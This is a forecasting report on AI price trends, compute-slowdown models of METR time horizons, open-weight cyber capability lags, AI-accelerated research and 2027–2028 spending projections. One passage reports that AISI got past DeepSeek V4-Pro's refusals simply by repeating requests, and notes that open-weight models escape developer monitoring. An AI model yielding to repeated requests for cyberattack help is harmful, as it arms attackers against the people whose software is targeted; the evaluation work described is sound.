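Prices for a fixed test score have fallen much faster than chip prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three tests. They fitted this equation to each test:

> ln(cost of running the test) = a + b × ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) + c × t

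Here s is the score as a fraction, t is time in years, and a, b and c are the numbers to estimate. The term with b accounts for higher scores costing more. c measures how the cost of a given score changes over time, and that cost falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year.

The main estimates include a model only if no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and the AIME problems come from practice papers for a mathematics competition.

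| Test | Data points | Yearly fall in cost, good-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall in cost, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.68 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The headline result is that costs fall five- to tenfold each year, but the evidence for software is very weak. The data are also consistent with the cost of a given SWE-bench score rising by 47% a year (an annual reduction factor of 0.68).

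Prices have fallen for several reasons. Anyone with suitable chips can download and host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year on the science and mathematics tests. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better methods, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. Closed models' prices fell faster, probably in part because competition reduced their developers' profit margins.

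OpenAI's July price cuts probably reflected both efficiency gains and competition. The company cut the price of Luna by 80% and of Terra, the mid-sized GPT-5.6 model, by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to more efficient systems. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that they came only three weeks after launch and that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

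### The price of the best score

The cost of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the best model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Both can happen because a higher score can take much more inference. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

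The tests contain the same tasks every year, so longer tasks can't explain this rise. The cost of doing the same work with leading models did go up, as Ord feared, but it started very low. Running SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars with some models. The set has 500 problems, so a $5,000 run would cost $10 per problem, the price of five minutes of the $120-an-hour engineer's time.

Higher spending also explains less of the progress in software than in science. Among good-value models, adjusting for cost cuts the measured rate of improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond and by about a fifth on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure is based on only 13 data points. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that coding benefited more from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without raising the price per token.

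The most capable model isn't always the most expensive. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led all three tests in Artificial Analysis's coding index, tying on one, and cost about 40% less per task than Claude Fable 5 and 10% less than Claude Opus 4.8. In AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attack cost less than half as much as its predecessor's. The cost of the best results has tended to rise over several years, but a new model can easily be an exception.

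### Is the burden temporary?

Epoch AI argues that high prices at the frontier matter less than Ord suggests because they don't last. All the models on his chart were among the best when they came out, so his analysis can't show how quickly other models later match them at a lower price.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but over eight months that is a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs in general fall five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the fivefold rate, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

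Epoch AI has since published a larger study, *The plunging price of thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. It finds that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the study tracks the cheapest model able to reach each score and counts all the tokens it uses. For example, it puts the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for lucky guesses, at $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months after o3's release, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

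The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports an average fall of 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut the price about 75-fold and 5-fold, respectively. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first developer to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors reach it too, though they did not test this.

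The study's five tests cover mathematics, science and games, but not software. The rate at which prices fall ranges from 39–43% a quarter for games to 50–52% for mathematics. Developers may also train models specifically for well-known tests, which would make prices seem to fall faster than they do for useful work. Few companies switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears, so most save less than the study implies.

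Epoch AI also sees a possible limit to the trend. Much of the saving comes from small models that imitate larger ones, and below some size a model may be unable to work as a capable agent, however well it is trained. Such a limit would affect long programming jobs more than exam questions.

### A price index with a slower fall

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall, using a method that statistical agencies apply to computers. The method estimates how price depends on quality, then measures how prices change when quality is held constant. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for text and code models and estimated each model's capability from many tests. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), while the prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement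 came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

Zhu's fall of 40% a year is less than twofold, compared with Epoch AI's 13-fold, but the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI follows a customer who always picks the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu covers all models on sale, including poor-value ones. Zhu's main index also tracks the price per token, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens. Half of the fall Zhu found came in February and September 2025, and there was no clear fall between January and July 2026.

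The price per completed task would be more useful for software, because an agent with cheap tokens can still run up a large bill. Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The direction of the result depends on the period and on how many months the index compares at a time:

| Method | Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
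|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7 months at a time | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13 months at a time | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes zero, so the data can't show whether completed tasks became cheaper or more expensive. Zhu withdrew an earlier version's per-task result for this reason. The main problem is that token use was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. The sample also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's study, so it can't confirm or refute the 13-fold fall. A reliable index would require measuring token use every month.

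### How soon open models catch up on security work

Open-weight models provide some of the best evidence on the price of a given level of skill in security work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a similar lag of four months for AI in general.

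AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 self-contained security tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The costs below use the developers' advertised prices and cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved on all five attempts.

| Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases | Cost per task, open model | Cost per task, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
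| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

Within half a year, the same work therefore became about 2.5 times cheaper in one case and 45 times cheaper in the other. The tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones, so the saving on difficult work may be smaller. AISI also ran the open models through other providers, whose prices may differ.

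The open models did less well on long attacks. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models for security even at its release. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made the least progress. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because they come from only a few ranges.

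It is also unclear whether the gap will stay this short. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in security skills in April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model would reach that level between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the newest leading models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, the part of the browser that runs web programs.

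A cheaper open model also lets more people use a skill. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users, but a developer loses those options once anyone can download its model. AISI met few refusals from the open models, and got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's by repeating the request a few times. The lag between closed and open models is therefore the time defenders have to use the best closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use similar skills cheaply and without supervision.

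## If compute growth slows, does progress slow with it?

METR measured its time horizons over years when the compute used for the largest models grew about fivefold annually, a pace that spending and chip supply can't sustain indefinitely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach long time horizons if compute grew more slowly. In the paper's equations, horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

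### From compute growth to horizon growth

The equations use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | The 50% time horizon |
| C | Training compute |
| E | Experimental compute |
| A | Efficiency factor: how much further each FLOP of training goes than it did with older methods |
| λ | How strongly extra experimental compute speeds up the search for better methods |
| β | How quickly new ideas get harder to find |
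| γ | The percentage by which the horizon grows when A × C grows by 1% |

The time horizon depends only on A × C, the effective compute:

> Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, so a better method can substitute for a larger training run.

The second equation describes how methods improve. It comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones:

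> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing both sides by A gives A's percentage growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, where E^λ and A^β rise equally fast. Whitfill and colleagues expect most of this adjustment to take months, not years. A slowdown in compute growth therefore slows progress in two ways, because training runs and the number of experiments that lead to better methods both grow more slowly.

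The growth rate of the horizon is γ times the combined growth rates of C and A. At OpenAI, compute and the horizon both grew steadily until 2025, which in these equations is possible only if γ stayed constant. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of the total, C and E both grow as fast as E + C. That gives the main result:

> d log Y/dt = k × d log(E + C)/dt, where k = γ × (1 + λ/β)

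Here d log Y/dt is the growth rate of the horizon and d log(E + C)/dt is the growth rate of research and development compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. This makes k about 0.89, so the horizon grows almost as fast as compute.

This formula uses logarithmic growth rates, so halving fivefold yearly growth means growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, compute takes two years to grow about fivefold instead of one. That slowdown would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months.

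### The test with Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Better methods should move the line upwards without changing its slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes, trained in much the same way.

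They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other tests. For the Llama models, they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. A single slope for all 30 data points explained most of the variation within each combination of model family and test, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). At that slope, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

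However, the largest models fell below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to work out how much compute a well-balanced training run would need to reach the same loss. With this adjustment, the R² rose to 0.949, but some of the bend remained.

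Letting the slope fall as compute increases raises the R² to 0.972. A more flexible curve nearly always fits better, so this is weak evidence that the returns to compute decline. But the choice of slope makes a large difference to the forecast below, where slower compute growth delays a one-week horizon by two years with a constant slope and by seven with a falling one.

The 30 points are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only two model families and each model appears once per test. None of the models is a reasoning model, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

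### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's compute from the company's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that, after 2030, compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its earlier rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

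| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week of work, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One month of work, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month of work, 80% reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months when the 50% horizon still needs four doublings to reach a month, the delay is 28 months. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, it needs another 2.3 doublings, and the delay is 44 months.

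The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the projected slowdown. Going from 50% to 80% reliability adds three years to the delay, or nearly 16 months for each of those 2.3 doublings. The doubling time must therefore rise from about seven months to nearly two years, so compute grows only about a third as fast as before.

Whitfill and colleagues present the forecast mainly as an illustration, and its starting point is already out of date. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. At their doubling time of 218 days, the best models would have reached about two and a half hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours on its enlarged task set. Reaching a month of work from there takes less than four doublings, so a slowdown would have less progress left to delay.

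### What the steady trends can't prove

Any two quantities that grow steadily will seem to rise in proportion. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so the same reasoning could link the horizon to hiring. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama and Qwen results would also fit other theories in which γ is constant. The best test would be to see whether the horizon's growth follows when compute growth changes.

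Instead, the horizon's growth changed first. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024 and a 90% acceleration in its own capabilities index to April 2024. If k is constant, 40% faster horizon growth would require compute to grow about 9.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a four-month doubling time for the horizon would require about 17-fold growth. OpenAI reports that its compute, measured in gigawatts, only about tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. Even Epoch AI's estimate, which accounts for better chips, is about fourfold a year.

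The equations could still hold over longer periods if the acceleration came from one-off changes. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models brought a sudden jump in performance and a trend two to three times as fast. Developers started to use more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so Epoch AI can't separate their effects. A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration.

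The equations have no term for inference compute or for the early gains that reinforcement learning produced with little compute. Once those gains run out, horizon growth may fall back to the pace that total compute allows. That would support the long-run proportionality, but we could infer little from k about any particular year.

Developers can also soften a slowdown by dividing their compute differently. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. According to the equations, raising that share to a fifth would eventually make the horizon about 30% longer, even though running fewer experiments would slow progress in methods. At a seven-month doubling time, that gain equals less than three months of progress, and a developer can't repeat it many times.

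### Adding researchers to the equations

In the main equations, better methods depend only on experimental compute, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix, using an estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI and experimental compute for one-third. With their figures, the growth of the horizon becomes:

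> growth of Y = 0.454 × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of research labour)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, if staff numbers kept growing 1.6-fold a year.

AI could make research labour grow much faster than hiring does. The next table applies the formula to different combinations of growth rates.

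| Compute growth per year | Research labour growth per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.6-fold | 7.6 months |
| 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 13.5 months |
| 2.2-fold | 8.4-fold | 7.6 months |
| 5-fold | 8.4-fold | 5.3 months |

Research labour would have to grow more than eightfold a year to cancel out a halving of compute growth. No company could hire that fast, but AI agents might provide the extra work. The formula is optimistic about how much they could help, because it assumes labour can replace experimental compute without limit. If researchers can't learn much without running large experiments, extra labour will help less and less.

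### How much do AI models speed up AI research?

Kwa and colleagues expected AI to take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. The best models are now close to that level, and AI companies report using them heavily. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging in November. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

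These figures measure activity, and an agent may produce much less in a day of work than a researcher does. Anthropic also rates its research work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work is at or above the level at which AI collaborates with a person. But Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic's chart of these ratings shows no tasks at the fully autonomous level.

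METR's investigation of Anthropic is better evidence because METR looked at the results of the research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of this acceleration but considers the number very uncertain.

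METR had reasons to doubt that such a speed-up was possible. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report, explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require a large increase in some other input. Since METR rules out faster growth in training compute, AI research labour is a likely candidate.

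That doesn't mean Anthropic could have managed with less compute, because its training compute was still growing. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times the old pace, and AI adds another 0.8. If compute growth halved, the 1.2 would fall to 0.6. If AI still added 0.8, total progress would be 1.4 times the old pace. AI's contribution might well shrink, however, because AI systems that do research need chips both to operate and to run experiments.

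The estimate could also be too high. METR acknowledges that the index it used favours tasks that are easy to check, that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, and that causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025. But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration if AI is taking over more of the research.

Staff surveys add little evidence. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as normal. METR gave these answers very little weight because people answered quickly and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing.

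Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In the same statement, he says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reaches a similar preliminary conclusion from two case studies, but adds that AI may not need to do open-ended research on its own to speed up the field.

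### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

If better AI produces better research, which produces better AI, progress might eventually continue to accelerate without more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this loop would have to be. Whitfill is one of the co-authors, and the starting point is again Jones's growth model, but this time AI capability feeds back into research. The condition for an acceleration that sustains itself is:

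> (return to research) × (research gain from capability) × (capability gain from efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency rises for each 1% increase in research effort. The research gain is how much more a laboratory gets done when its models improve, and the capability gain is how much the models improve when their training becomes more efficient. If the product of the three is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

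Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents launched is 9%, based on how much faster engineers say they work.

Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of 0.6. An outside improvement worth one point would lead to another 0.6 points, those to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. AI assistance would therefore greatly increase the long-run benefit of extra chips and staff, but progress would still depend on them. As long as the loop strength stays constant below 1, halving the growth of every outside input halves the long-run rate of progress, because AI's contribution also grows half as fast.

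A feedback loop that is getting stronger could hide a compute slowdown for a while. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising, and because of this and the very poor data, they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's findings, published seven weeks later, also suggest that the 9% has been rising.

Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that point, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply about 1.7 times. Continued growth at the recent pace might close the smaller gap in a few years.

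Naam relies partly on OpenAI's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that their 80% horizon in July was about 15 minutes, compared with roughly four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if METR's horizons had kept pace with Epoch AI's index. He admits that the two sets of tasks differ. Low autonomy doesn't rule out a large speed-up, because most of the help METR heard about at Anthropic came from AI assisting people.

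### Can AI researchers manage with fewer experiments?

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) base their case for a strong feedback loop on full automation of AI research, which they think could overcome diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that a single developer's chips could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI systems reached that level at today's running costs. The leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

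Those researchers would still have to share the chips available for experiments. Whether the last two rows of the table above are realistic depends largely on how far labour can replace experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

Choosing experiments better could make each one more useful. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run. The benefit of better choices, measured as a multiple of experimental compute, at first doubled with every 15.7 points on Epoch AI's index. Since a break in the trend, it has doubled with every 4.6 points. At the newer rate, a 14-point rise in the index over a year would make each unit of experimental compute about eight times as productive.

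That would more than make up for a large slowdown in chips, but the researchers describe their projections as naive extrapolations. Each task ran on a single H100 and gave fast, clear results. A leading laboratory has to judge ideas that may look good in a small test but fail in a large training run, as Khatri and colleagues found with some reinforcement learning methods.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI keeps improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the total would fall only by half, so the acceleration would be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Anthropic's recent speed-up could be one, although METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks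 changed several times during the investigation.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas expect the loop to stay weak because each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and good ideas are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a rapid acceleration. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved suddenly because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. The gain will be much smaller if most of that work has to wait for experiments.

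This dispute matters less for ordinary programming and for finding flaws that crash a program than for most other work, because the results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could include coding and parts of mathematics while the rest of the economy changed much less. Slower compute growth might then hold back these skills less than the ability to decide what a program should do, or to recognise a harmless-looking request that breaks the program owner's rules.

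## What do current spending plans imply for 2027 and 2028?

A large data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the compute for 2027 and 2028 models will come from sites that already exist or are under construction. Spending plans are a fair guide to how many chips those sites will hold, but a much poorer guide to what the resulting models will be able to do.

### From a purchase to a finished model

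Chips make up most of a data center's cost, and companies buy them only when the building is nearly ready. Most of the capex they report for 2027 will therefore pay for chips in buildings they began in 2025 or 2026.

New chips take perhaps three to six months to go into service, and developers may not release a model as soon as it is trained. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and had released none of them when METR published its findings in November. A chip sold in July 2027 might go into service between October and January 2028, so models trained on it will mostly reach customers in 2028.

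Much of what the models of 2027 can do depends on chips bought in 2026. Ekonomim's *UBS* gives the bank's totals for AI capex as $506 billion in 2025 and $998 billion in 2026. If chips kept improving at their usual rate, the 2026 spending bought about 2.9 times as much new compute as the year before. Any slowdown from a chip shortage is unlikely to show in released models before late 2027.

### A projection from the UBS forecasts

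Multiplying the yearly growth in UBS's AI capex forecasts, here in trillions of dollars, by the 1.49-fold gain in price-performance gives the growth in new compute:

> 2027: (1.4 ÷ 1.0) × 1.49 ≈ 2.1-fold
>
> 2028: (1.5 ÷ 1.4) × 1.49 ≈ 1.6-fold

Suppose that the time horizon grows in strict proportion to compute, as in the equations of Whitfill and colleagues. Its doubling time then lengthens as compute growth slows:

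> new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(past growth) ÷ ln(new growth)

The old doubling time is about four months. Epoch AI offers two possible figures for past growth in compute, 2.5-fold a year for chip sales and fivefold a year for the largest training runs.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so the table starts the projection from a one-week horizon at the end of 2026.

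| Past growth in compute | Doubling time in 2027 | Doubling time in 2028 | Horizon at end of 2027 | Horizon at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 5 months | 8 months | 5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 5-fold a year | 9 months | 14 months | 2.6 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| No slowdown, for comparison | 4 months | 4 months | 8 weeks | 64 weeks |

The assumed rate of past compute growth matters so much because it determines how much compute each doubling of the horizon seems to have needed. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it doubled every nine months, and the horizon doubled 2.3 times in that period. If compute grew fivefold a year, it doubled every 5.2 months, and the horizon doubled only 1.3 times in that period. In the second case, each doubling of the horizon needed far more compute, so slower growth in supply would delay progress more.

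The 2.5-fold row compares future chip sales with past chip sales, while the fivefold row compares them with past training runs. The second comparison is fair only if the largest runs suddenly stop growing faster than the supply of chips. The equations use a laboratory's total research and development compute. With OpenAI's fourfold growth as the baseline, the doubling times would be 7.5 months in 2027 and 12 months in 2028.

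This is only an illustration, because the horizon and compute have not moved together over short periods. The calculation also omits the delay between buying chips and releasing a model, so the slowdown would come some months later than the table shows.

### How long can the laboratories outgrow the supply?

Laboratories can postpone a slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They can also keep using chips bought in earlier years when sales growth slows.

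The next table starts from the end of 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute had roughly tripled in a year and OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of it. It assumes sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and will follow the UBS projection after that, and that no chips are retired. The last column shows the share the two companies would need if their compute quadrupled every year.

| Year | Growth in the world's stock | Share needed at the end of the year |
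|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.7-fold | 23–30% |
| 2027 | 2.3-fold | 39–52% |
| 2028 | 1.9-fold | 82% to more than 100% |

Fourfold growth looks possible in 2027, although Google, Meta and others would have to rent out many chips they might prefer to use. Fourfold growth in 2028 would leave almost no chips for anyone else. If the UBS forecasts are right, the two laboratories could avoid most of the slowdown in 2027 but would face it in 2028.

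### Errors in the spending forecast

UBS has a poor record of predicting this boom. In November 2025 it forecast AI capex of $571 billion for 2026 and $4.7 trillion for 2026 to 2030, according to Euro2day's *Δαπάνες $4,7 τρισ. για ΑΙ έως το 2030 προβλέπει η UBS*. Its current forecast for 2026 is 75% higher, and its latest forecasts for 2026 to 2028 total $3.9 trillion.

For new compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, AI capex would have to reach about $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $2.8 trillion in 2028. The 2027 figure is only 20% above the UBS forecast, and last year's forecast missed by much more than that. The 2028 figure is almost double the forecast, and that much would be very hard to finance.

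A narrower UBS estimate, which covers only the major technology companies, implies no slowdown in 2027. The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027* reports that UBS expects these companies' spending to rise from just over $600 billion in 2026 to just over $1 trillion in 2027. That is growth of about two-thirds, enough to buy 2.5 times as much new compute as in 2026. UBS thinks spending growth could peak in 2027, as cash flows weaken and investors become less eager to buy the companies' bonds.

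Memory prices could make the projection far too optimistic. According to Ekonomim, UBS expected in September that spending on memory would rise from $367 billion in 2026 to $923 billion in 2027, while all other AI spending would fall from $631 billion to $525 billion. If memory spending added no computing power, new compute would grow by just 24% in 2027, and the doubling time would be 17 months even under the 2.5-fold baseline.

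That is a lower limit, because some of the extra money will buy more memory, which AI models need. But on these figures the whole 2027 increase in AI capex goes to memory, so 2.1-fold growth is probably too high unless prices fall. Epoch AI's quarterly counts of chips sold will be a better guide than the dollar totals.

Chips can also sit idle after their owners have paid for them. UBS warns that shortages of power, transmission lines and data centres could delay the chips' use, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027*.

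### Spending more on each task

Customers and testers can make up for slower progress in models by letting them use more tokens per task. In AISI's security tests, using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long. At that rate, closing the gap between the fivefold row and the unslowed trend in 2027 would take nearly six times as many tokens per task. Closing it again in 2028 would take a further increase of nearly ten times.

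Budgets were already growing while the horizon doubled every four months, so they would have to grow even faster to offset a chip shortage. Spending can rise quickly. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use more than doubled to $23,000. If the median kept growing by 62% a month, it would reach almost $800,000 a day after a year.

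Running agents also uses chips that are needed for training and experiments. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. A laboratory that makes this trade gets more work from its current model but has less compute to develop the next one.

### Forecasts of very rapid progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. It defines this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on entirely than use a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its contributors think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive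 before 2028.

They used several methods:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
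| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because, unlike the first three methods, it lets each advance in automation speed up the next. Those three methods also extend trends from a period when chip supply was growing very quickly, so slower compute growth could delay their dates.

Much of the evidence behind these dates comes from one company. The forecasters found METR's report on Anthropic more persuasive than anything else, and they read it as showing that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One way to get this number is to take METR's estimate that scores grew 1.9 times as fast and attribute 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. But 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about the difficulty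 of test questions. With the same 80% share, AI's effect could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5 times.

METR found that Anthropic's scores on its internal index were rising by about 29 points a year, up from 15. On Epoch AI's similar index, each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five points, according to Naam. If the same ratio holds for Anthropic's index, the horizon of its models should double about every two months. Faisal puts the doubling time at 3.6 months in METR's newest measurements, which cover public models. Either Anthropic's unreleased models are improving unusually fast, or a point on its index corresponds to a smaller increase in the horizon.

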